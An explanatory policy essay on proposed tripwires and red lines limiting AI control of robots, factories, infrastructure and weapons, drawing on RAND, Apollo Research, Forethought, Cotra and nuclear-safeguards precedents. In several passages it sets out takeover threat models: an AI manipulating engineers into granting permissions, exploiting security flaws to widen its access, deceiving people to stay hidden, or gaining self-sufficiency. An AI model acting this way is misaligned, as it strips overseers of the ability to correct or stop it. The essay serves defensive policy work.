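# Proposed tripwires on AI control of physical infrastructure and weapons

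## What a tripwire on physical power is, and why some want one

In AI safety, a tripwire is a measurable condition set ahead of a danger, paired with an action that people agree in advance to take once the condition is met. The tripwires that AI companies have adopted mostly concern knowledge and skill, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Other proposals concern physical power, meaning how many factories, robots, power grids or weapons AI systems control and whether people could take that control back. Supporters of these proposals fear a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control.

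A tripwire differs from an indicator and from a red line. An indicator is a tracked quantity, such as the number of robots one company can reprogram over the internet. It becomes a tripwire only when it has a threshold and a response attached, as when a government halts robot shipments at a set number. A red line prohibits some use or behaviour outright, whatever its benefits. If a government bans armed robots altogether, the first armed robot breaks the red line.

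### The five parts, in one example

Manufacturers use an update channel to send new software to robots they have already sold. The channel consists of servers and the cryptographic keys that make robots accept the software. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has warned that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving a hostile AI. A government might respond by capping each channel at, say, 100,000 robots. To work, the cap would need an indicator, a threshold, reporting, verification and a response.

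The indicator is the number of robots that would accept an update from the channel today. This differs from the number sold because it excludes scrapped robots and includes those from other brands that license the same software. The threshold is 100,000 robots, and someone has to justify it with an argument about how much harm a fleet of that size could do. The manufacturer reports its count every month. Because it has the best data but also the strongest reason to understate the count, an outside inspector checks the count against server logs and component purchases, and buys a few robots to test whose keys they accept. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point about pauses in AI development, saying that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails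 for AI* (2026).

The response is what happens when the 100,001st robot crosses the threshold. For example, shipments might stop until the manufacturer has split the fleet between two channels, with a different organisation holding the keys to each. A rule under which the regulator "will consider appropriate measures" includes only an indicator and a threshold, with no response.

Even the simple rule in this example would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could set up three subsidiaries with 99,000 robots each and have the same engineers write and send every update. The rule would therefore have to define a channel by who can push code to the robots, regardless of which companies are named on the paperwork.

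### What a model can do and what it is connected to

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which Karnofsky (2024) wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses "tripwire" to mean a capability of the model itself. His tripwires are part of if-then commitments, under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if its model has capability X, and will delay release or further development if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published similar frameworks, with little explanation of how they chose their thresholds.

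Karnofsky suggested choosing tripwire capabilities that are connected to a plausible threat and might emerge relatively soon. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, because an easy fix needs no elaborate commitment. The damage without them should be very high, with a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The capability should also be described exactly enough to help people design a "limit eval", the hardest test of it that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, that might mean having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty.

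Two of the six resulting candidates concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, and the others concern mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. None involves control of a machine, because Karnofsky explicitly assumes that AI acts as a remote worker would, writing code and using the internet but doing nothing that needs physical presence. He also leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability for others to work out, so his sketch covers indicators well but gives little detail on reporting and verification.

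For physical power, the bigger problem is that capability tests measure only the model, while the danger also depends on what the model is connected to. A model will get the same test scores whether it answers questions in a chat window or opens valves at a waterworks.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, start from the installation. They judge the understanding of how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control too limited to build policy on, and turn to three things that people outside the model can set:

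- The deployment context is the use that people intend for the system, together with the environment they put it in.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the environment offers the system.
- Permissions are the authorisations the system has to use them.

At the waterworks, the deployment context is critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger a society. A data link to the valve controllers is an affordance. The AI's permissions determine whether it may open a valve itself or only recommend that an engineer do so. Stix and colleagues would have the operator first ask whether a failure could cascade into other systems, then ask whether the job needs the link, and then cut permissions to the minimum the task requires. They also warn that a future system might manipulate a poorly informed engineer into granting it more permissions.

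These steps are review questions without thresholds, but they point to things a regulator could count, such as the number of waterworks where an AI is connected to the valves, or the share of its commands that take effect without a person's approval. An inspector can check both without understanding the inside of a neural network, which is the main attraction of this second kind of tripwire. Its weakness is that access can grow without anyone granting it. Apollo Research's summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes a "state of vulnerability" in which at least one advanced system has, or could get, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a disaster. People might bring that about by handing over access for efficiency. An AI might also exploit security flaws to widen its own access, in which case the official register of permissions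 would understate the danger.

Apollo expects society to reach this state eventually, unless it manages the economic and strategic pressure to deploy AI in high-stakes settings. The argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities. Its most persuasive step is the modest claim that even perfectly aligned systems can malfunction, and that no one has ever ruled out every unknown way a complex technology could fail.

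### Why physical power in particular

Software depends on people who own the buildings, run the power stations and replace the broken parts. As a last resort, those people can correct an AI system by stopping that work. Their ability to do so weakens as AI systems take over the machines, and it would disappear with self-sufficient AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term for AI systems with the chips, power, factories and robots to maintain and expand themselves without any human work.

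The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats access as a precondition for loss of control. AI systems must have dangerous capabilities and also operate in settings where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would still have to get much better at before doomsday became possible, including long-term autonomous planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown, and gaining access to real-world systems. Access differs from the other items because people can simply give it to AI.

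RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2025, is the most detailed attempt to say how much physical control an AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

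The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too dispersed for the blasts to reach everyone, the fires would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent. The AI would still have to find the communities that had shut themselves off, and infect them or kill them by other means. RAND could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out.

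The geoengineering scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called this a true extinction threat but acknowledged that AI's role in it was unclear.

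Across all the scenarios, RAND found that an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. integration with key cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled machinery such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
3. a way to keep itself running once no people are left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuasion and deception to win people's help and stay hidden.

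Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. The requirements can serve as indicators, though some are much easier to track than others. Nobody can directly measure an AI's objective, and successful deception is hidden by definition. Integration with machinery and independence from human maintenance leave visible traces, such as network connections, staffing levels and deliveries of spare parts. The case for watching physical power therefore rests partly on its being easier to observe. RAND's requirements include no numbers, so a regulator would have to set the thresholds.

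Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. He favours research on AI safety but opposes shutting AI development down, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with the extinction study, derives three further risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

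Critics of the study think it should have treated permanent loss of human control, rather than extinction, as the catastrophe. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The critics cite the Dutch surrender of 1940, which came after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million. An AI that had gained lasting control over humanity could then do as it liked, by any method and over any length of time, so it would hardly matter whether warheads can reach every island.

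This objection seems right but incomplete, and RAND's findings do not contradict it, because the team deliberately asked a narrower question. Taking control by force still requires physical power, though much less than causing extinction does. In May 1940, Germany had an army in the Netherlands and aircraft that made its threat of more bombing credible. The objection is therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but physical power remains a useful indicator. RAND's third requirement also still matters to some extent, because human technicians could refuse to work for an AI that needs them. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since occupiers have long relied on the labour of the people they occupied, and an AI could pay, threaten or deceive its technicians. A count of machines under AI control would miss an AI that worked through people in this way.

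### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for international limits on AI, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks for prohibitions. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have since signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

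The call itself contains no specific red lines, but the organisers separately list examples, several of which concern physical power. One would forbid states to hand nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. Another would forbid weapons that kill without meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which a person must understand a weapon's use of force and be able to decide on it or stop it. A third would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. A "termination principle" would forbid developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately once they lose meaningful control of it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, adds the operation of critical infrastructure without human oversight. Neither list includes factories or robot fleets.

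Critics reply that a red line is a threshold that everyone can see somebody cross, after which drastic action follows, and that most of these proposals don't set one. Terms like "uncontrolled release" and "meaningful human control" are so general that people could argue about when the line was crossed. A ban on AI that "threatens a substantial share of jobs" would be no clearer.

The organisers answer that the call was a first step and that scientists and diplomats have to settle the definitions. They also argue that a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still work, as with the maximum accident probabilities that regulators set for aircraft and nuclear plants. The OECD essay describes a method of fixing one boundary where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Developers would then have to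 prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side. The essay concedes that developers of many current language models probably cannot do this, and concludes that they must redesign their systems. Governments that took this literally would ban much of what is now on the market, which may help explain why they have been slow to adopt it.

The critics are right about the examples as they stand, but some could be made precise fairly easily, mostly those about connections. An engineer could determine whether a missile can launch without an officer's action by checking the wiring and procedures, without predicting how any AI will behave.

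### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The organisers had hoped the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define a set of red lines at its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres opened that meeting by appealing for far-reaching worldwide controls, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body.

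On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies went into more detail in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China did not. The declaration outlines most parts of a tripwire. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models and to independent third-party evaluation. They also promise to work on information sharing and early warning, but commit only to "exploring" whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting serious incidents would help. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control.

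The declaration sets no threshold at which a developer must use the shutdown mechanism. It also contains no list of prohibitions and does not mention robots, power grids or autonomous weapons. The words "within their control" also matter, because a developer that can switch off its own servers may be unable to stop a copy of its model that a customer runs inside a factory.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. That timetable runs well past the Call's deadline. The American and Chinese presidents had already reached a narrower understanding in 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the decision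 to use them must rest with human beings alone. In the same speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he again urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which they had not yet done.

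## How early the line must be drawn

Robots keep multiplying while officials read reports, send out inspectors and debate what to do. A government that waits until there are dangerously many robots will therefore act after the number has grown well beyond that point. It has to draw its line lower, and how much lower depends on how fast the robots multiply and how long the government takes to respond.

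### The placement rule

The calculation needs three quantities:

- L, the dangerous level, is the number of robots at which people could no longer take control back. It could equally be a number of factories or megawatts.
- D, the response delay, is the time it takes to report, check, decide and act once the number has crossed the line.
- d, the doubling time, is the time in which the number becomes twice as large.

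Suppose there are T robots when the number crosses the line. After one doubling time there are 2T, after two there are 4T, and after D years there are T × 2^(D/d), because D years contain D/d doublings. The response comes in time only if this number is no larger than L. Rearranging gives the highest safe position for the line:

T ≤ L × 2^(−D/d)

The lead time is the time between when the line is crossed and when the danger arrives. It equals d × log₂(L/T), and the rule in effect requires it to be at least as long as the response delay.

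This example uses a response delay of two years, with perhaps three months for reporting and inspection, nine months for governments to decide, and a year to carry out the decision. The last column of the table uses 10 million robots as a purely illustrative danger level.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Highest safe line | Line if L is 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | one third | 79% of L | 7.9 million |
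| 1 year | 2 | 25% of L | 2.5 million |
| 6 months | 4 | 6% of L | 625,000 |
| 1 month | 24 | less than a ten-millionth of L | less than one robot |

A slow government response makes little difference when the number of robots doubles every six years. But if the number doubles every month, the line would have to be drawn below one robot, so no count of robots can serve as a tripwire. The government would have to ban growth that fast in advance or respond much faster.

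The rule depends only on the ratio of D to d, so halving the response delay helps as much as doubling the doubling time. If robots double every year and the government can respond within a month, the line can be drawn at 94% of L instead of 25%.

The regulator also has to allow for unreported robots. If reports cover only 70% of robots, a line meant for 25% of L must be set at 17.5% of L in the reported count (0.7 × 25). If the regulator left it at 25%, the true number would already be about 36% of L when the reported count reached the line. With a doubling time of one year, that would leave about 18 months to respond instead of 24. This correction works only if the regulator knows the unreported share and that share stays the same. If unreported robots multiply faster than reported ones, the reported total might not reach the line until long after the true total has passed L.

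### How fast robots might multiply

The rule is only as reliable as the doubling time used in it. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is a useful starting point, though they call it rough and express limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. They report that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. They estimate by two methods that the first doublings might take about a year once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so that robots can do all the work of making more robots. This estimate assumes today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour.

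One way to estimate how quickly factories could double their own stock is to compare the value of their buildings and machines with the value they produce in a year. A $1 billion factory that produces $1 billion of new factories and machines a year can double the stock in a year. Davidson and Hadshar give $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of physical capital for American manufacturing in 2022, which implies a doubling time of about two years.

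Both figures must be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added (its output minus the materials and services it buys) at $2.6845 trillion in 2022. The capital figure cannot be in billions because CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data vendor's copy of official statistics, shows that the accommodation industry alone held $579 billion of fixed assets that year. The mistake does not affect the result, since $5.4 trillion divided by $2.68 trillion is still about two years.

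Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year figure in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and highly capable AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly one year or less. The data support the two-year figure, but the reduction to one year is a judgement. Manufacturing also produces food and medicines, not just machines, and it depends on mines and power stations that would have to grow with it.

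The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That estimate is too optimistic, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubled every few months would constantly need new factories, and their cost would have to be recovered within one doubling. Builders would also have to finish in weeks factories that now take one to two years. These costs and delays stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years, so the estimate rises to between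 one and two years. It then falls to about one year or less, because AI would replace engineers and managers, who may account for half the cost of a robot.

Forethought is right to give this method less weight. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while human workers are scarce enough to earn today's wages, and millions of robots would end that scarcity.

Both methods suggest a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix to the note concludes more cautiously that the first doublings would probably take a few years. With a response delay of two years, the line falls at 25% of L if the doubling time is one year and at 63% if it is three years.

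A newer estimate, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), includes the mines and power stations. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed that machines did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017. Output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need closer to two years.

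This supports Forethought's figure with better data, but Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest their comparison of capital with output, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Both estimates describe how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted growth above all. That is the right assumption for a safety margin, but it probably gives too fast a rate for a forecast.

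Binder also modelled the transition years, when few automated factories exist, and found that different parts of the economy would grow at very different speeds. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Growth from 100,000 robots to 20 million in four years, for example, means a doubling about every six months. If responding takes two years, a regulator could at first set the line for electricity at 71% of its dangerous level, but would have to set the line for robots at about 7%. A regulator therefore needs the doubling time of what it counts, because a figure for the whole economy could mislead it badly.

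### When growth speeds up

The rule is based on a constant doubling time, but Forethought expects the doubling time to shrink. If better technology makes robots twice as easy to build, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy data on how quickly robots become cheaper with experience, so they used data from other industries. Production had to double between 1 and 10 times to halve costs in chemicals, between 1 and 2.5 times in hardware, and about 3 times in the economy as a whole. They concluded that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

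If 100,000 robots double in number in a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years and bring the number to 800,000. The next three take 18 months and bring it to 6.4 million. Three more take nine months and bring it to 51.2 million. Each block of three takes half as long as the one before, so the total (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 years and so on) stays under six years however many blocks follow.

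Physical limits would eventually break the pattern. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that things with brains can copy themselves that fast, but not that an industry with mines and chip factories could. The energy limit is very distant. Using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots, if each needed as much power as a human body.

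Suppose the dangerous level is 51.2 million robots, which the stock reaches after 5.25 years. A government that needs two years to respond must start by 3.25 years, when there are about 1.1 million robots, or 2.2% of the dangerous level. A regulator who measured a doubling time of one year at the start and used the simple rule would have drawn the line at 25%, or 12.8 million robots, which the stock reaches only six months before the dangerous level.

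Updating the measurement only partly helps. Once the doubling time had fallen to six months, the regulator would move the line to 3.2 million robots, and the alarm would come 15 months before the danger. To get the full two years of warning, the regulator has to work backwards from L using a forecast that includes acceleration nobody has observed yet.

How early the line must be drawn depends heavily on the forecast. The whole series would take just under ten years if growth sped up twofold after every five doublings, but less than two years if it did so after every doubling. In the faster case, a government that takes two years to respond would have to act before the first doubling began.

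### Two precedents from nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have long set their targets by lead time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. Its counterpart to L is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

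"Conversion time", the counterpart to lead time, is how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months if it is in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the country has secretly prepared everything else.

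In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA stated that the time to detect a diversion should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb components. It set goals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside used fuel, three months for the same materials inside it, and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check most often the material that could be used in a bomb soonest. They could work to longer goals in countries where they had found no sign of undeclared material.

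In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) argued that these goals were inadequate. He accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, partly because Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore considered a goal of one month too long to catch a bomb being made. He also thought it too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff could hardly finish their report to its board in that time. Cochran also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high.

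The criticism shows that a goal that allows the whole conversion time for detection leaves no time to decide on a response and carry it out. Such a goal may still deter a government that fears exposure, which is one purpose of safeguards, but it can't be relied on to stop one that has decided to go ahead.

In negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, American officials measured the time they would have to act by "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon. In April 2015 the White House put it at two to three months and announced terms that would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. According to USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), a transcript of an official briefing, President Obama had made this the minimum requirement. PBS reported that Obama and his secretary of state argued that a year was enough to detect a secret push for a bomb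 and respond to it.

The negotiators could then work backwards from a one-year breakout time to a number of centrifuges. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen wrote shortly before the April announcement, explains the calculation. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of work, and Iran's basic centrifuge could do at most about one unit a year. The 9,000 centrifuges then running would therefore need six to seven months, and the 5,060 that the deal allowed would need about a year.

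The deal also had to limit Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, because much of the enrichment work was already done. With that stock, the 9,000 machines would need only three months. Iran agreed to cut the stock from about 10,000 kilograms to 300.

Experts disagreed about whether a year was enough. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would catch an open violation within about two weeks. If Iran hid a violation, laboratory results would take at least two months and a second round of samples another month, which he thought would leave only three or four months to act. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* also argued that a year was too short. But Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, argued that air strikes could begin within days, so it made little practical difference whether breakout took 6, 12 or 24 months.

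These experts had different responses in mind, and some responses take longer than others. Diplomacy takes months, while an air strike takes days. A regulator similarly has to choose a response before deciding where to draw a line on robots.

The agreed margin did not last, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen to three to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). An unnamed American diplomat quoted by Crisis Group later warned that breakout time would soon approach the "margin of error", since inspectors visited only about once a week. Monthly reports on robots would have the same problem if the number of robots doubled every month.

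The Arms Control Association also pointed out that breakout time measures a country's capability, not its intent. Iran's breakout time shrank without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. A count of robots also measures only capability.

The comparison with robots fails in three respects. The most important is that centrifuges, unlike robots, can't build more of themselves. If the response delay doubles, negotiators have to halve the number of centrifuges they allow. But if robots double every year and the response delay goes from two years to four, the regulator has to lower the line from 25% of L to 6%. The dangerous amount of uranium is also known from physics to within a factor of about eight, even if Cochran is right, while nobody has a comparable figure for robots. And a country can run a civilian nuclear industry without weapons-grade uranium, so it loses little by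 giving that up, whereas robots would be valuable to thousands of companies with no harmful intent.

Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors have missed a great deal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts that, after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was found to have run a large secret weapons programme, part of it near sites under inspection. The 70% example requires inspectors to correct their count for what they miss, but they cannot do this for a programme they do not know exists.

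### Sudden jumps and an unknown dangerous level

The placement rule assumes that the number of AI-controlled robots rises gradually to L, but a software update could put a large existing fleet under AI control overnight. If the number doubles every year and the response takes two years, any jump past 25% of L leaves too little time to respond, wherever the line is drawn. The regulator then has to limit the size of the possible jump, for example by capping how many robots each update channel can reach.

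Power can also jump without any change in the number of robots, so a count of robots would miss it. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers before it replaces them, using cameras and earphones to tell them how to do each job better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers, better-run companies and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, which is more than three doublings.

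The other difficulty is that nobody knows L. Even RAND gave no numbers for its extinction requirements, and L would fall as the robots became more capable. If the regulator's estimate of L is ten times too high, a line at 25% of the estimate is two and a half times the true dangerous level, so the alarm would come after that level had been passed. Using the lowest plausible value is more cautious but would cause more false alarms.

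Accelerating growth makes the exact value of L less important. In the worked case above, if the acceleration continues, the number of robots passes any level within six years. A government that takes two years to respond must therefore start by the end of the fourth year, when there are 3.2 million robots. The line belongs at 1.1 million robots if L is 51.2 million, and it still belongs below 3.2 million if L is a thousand times higher.

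A regulator could also set the line on the growth rate and act when the doubling time falls below, say, two years. That requires no estimate of L, but it would also catch harmless start-ups, such as one that goes from 50 robots to 200 in a year and so has a doubling time of six months. The rule would have to apply only above a minimum number of robots, and to choose that number the regulator would again have to guess how many robots are dangerous.

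## Limits on factories that run and expand without people

Another kind of limit would apply only to production systems that can maintain and expand themselves without human work, so ordinary automation would stay legal. Setting this limit doesn't require guessing how many robots are dangerous, because as long as a factory needs people, they can stop it by staying home, whether it has a hundred robots or ten thousand.

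### Self-sufficiency and the steps towards it

Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a test for self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. A population of AI systems passes if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to repair the power stations and data centres it runs on. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch those into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

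Cotra's definition depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI might not be able to build the robots it needed in time. Cotra expects companies to close this gap between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do within a couple of years, because automation would make chip production faster and cheaper. A government that wanted to keep the gap open could regulate which facilities AI runs, since their operation would be visible.

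Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks, so a tripwire set at full self-sufficiency could trigger too late.

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she defined three milestones by how much a sector would produce without its people or without its machines. At adequacy, the machines can produce something on their own, however little. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. The table applies these definitions to an imaginary chip plant.

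| Milestone reached | Wafers a week, people and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Adequacy | 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 300 |

At adequacy this plant would lose 95% of its output without people and 70% without AI. The losses add up to more than 100% because production depends on people and machines working together. Cotra's own example is farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people.

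She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She thought that research was already very close to adequacy, and that production would follow once AI had learned physical skills and companies had built enough machines for it to operate. She expects that by the time production reaches supremacy, every country will depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

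Adequacy in production matters most for a tripwire, because once a system reaches it, people could no longer stop the system completely by walking away. It doesn't guarantee growth, though, because 50 wafers a week might not replace the chips that wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) gives a numerical threshold for humanoid robots. It divides the number of new robots that each working robot accounts for in a year by the share of robots that retire in a year, and the population grows by itself if the ratio is above 1. If robots last ten years on average, a tenth retire each year. When each robot accounts for 0.08 new ones a year, the ratio is 0.8 and the population shrinks unless people build more. At 0.12 the ratio is 1.2 and the population grows, though it takes about 35 years to double.

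The full formula allows for robots becoming more or less productive as their number grows:

P = (r/δ) × e^(K × a)

Here r is the yearly production per robot when there are very few robots, δ is the yearly retirement rate, a is the number of robots in billions, and K is positive if a larger population makes each robot more productive. Growth sustains itself when P is above 1. If r/δ is 0.9 and K is 0.1, this requires more than about 1.05 billion robots.

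A regulator could not use this threshold today. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure robots' production and retirement separately, and that there are no data to estimate K from. Their single production rate also combines mining, energy, chips, assembly and transport, and they note that robots would have to take over all of these linked chains to be fully autonomous.

### Testing whether a sector still needs people

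AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. The owner of the imaginary plant would see 1,000 wafers a week whether AI alone could make none or 50. Cotra points out that nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could barely run it. Normal operation would therefore give no sign of the change.

A regulator would have to deliberately check whether a plant can run without people. Inspectors could send the staff out for a set period, keep them on call for emergencies, and record how much the plant makes, what breaks and whether the machines repair it. The test has to last longer than the plant's stockpiles, because a plant with three months of spare parts can pass a one-month test without being able to make any of them.

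Testing plants one at a time also isn't enough, since each would draw on suppliers that people still run. The regulator would need results for every stage of AI production, from mining and power to chip-making equipment, construction and robot repair. Averaging those results would be a mistake. If nine stages out of ten can run without people, the average is 90%, but the whole system still stops when it runs out of what the tenth stage supplies.

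Engineers who plan factories in space have long faced this problem. For a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed, Freitas (1981) examined "quantitative materials closure", a measure of how far a factory can supply its own materials. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) sets separate conditions for different classes of goods, because surplus steel can't replace missing electronics or actuators, the devices that move a robot's joints. It is therefore useful for a regulator to know which stage is weakest and how many months existing stocks could cover for it.

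### Why "robots build robots" is a poor threshold

According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the Japanese company FANUC opened a $38 million plant in January 1981 where robots made robots, with nobody present for one or two shifts out of three. A tripwire triggered by robots building robots would have gone off that month. Since 2001, FANUC has run an unlit factory near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other FANUC robots day and night. The computer scientist Toby Walsh describes it as fully automated in IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025).

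Some people still work in these factories. A press report in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) mentions about four people on a factory floor the size of a football field. Slashdot's *The Factory Where Robots Build Robots*, a summary of a Bloomberg profile, reports that about 80% of the company's assembly work is automated.

Assembly is also only the last stage of making a robot. FANUC describes highly automated factories that machine metal, press and cast motor parts, mould plastic parts and make cabinets for robot controllers. That is an unusually large share of a robot for one company to make. But the metal still comes from other companies' mines and smelters, the chips from semiconductor plants, the bearings from specialist manufacturers and the electricity from power stations. Technicians have to fix the breakdowns that the robots cannot.

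Most of the finished robots also leave the factory. When FANUC made its 750,000th robot, it was producing about 8,000 a month, and its largest customers were car makers and their suppliers, according to IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, so very few of the robots can have helped to build another FANUC factory. Production depended on what customers would buy, and it stopped when the storage space was full.

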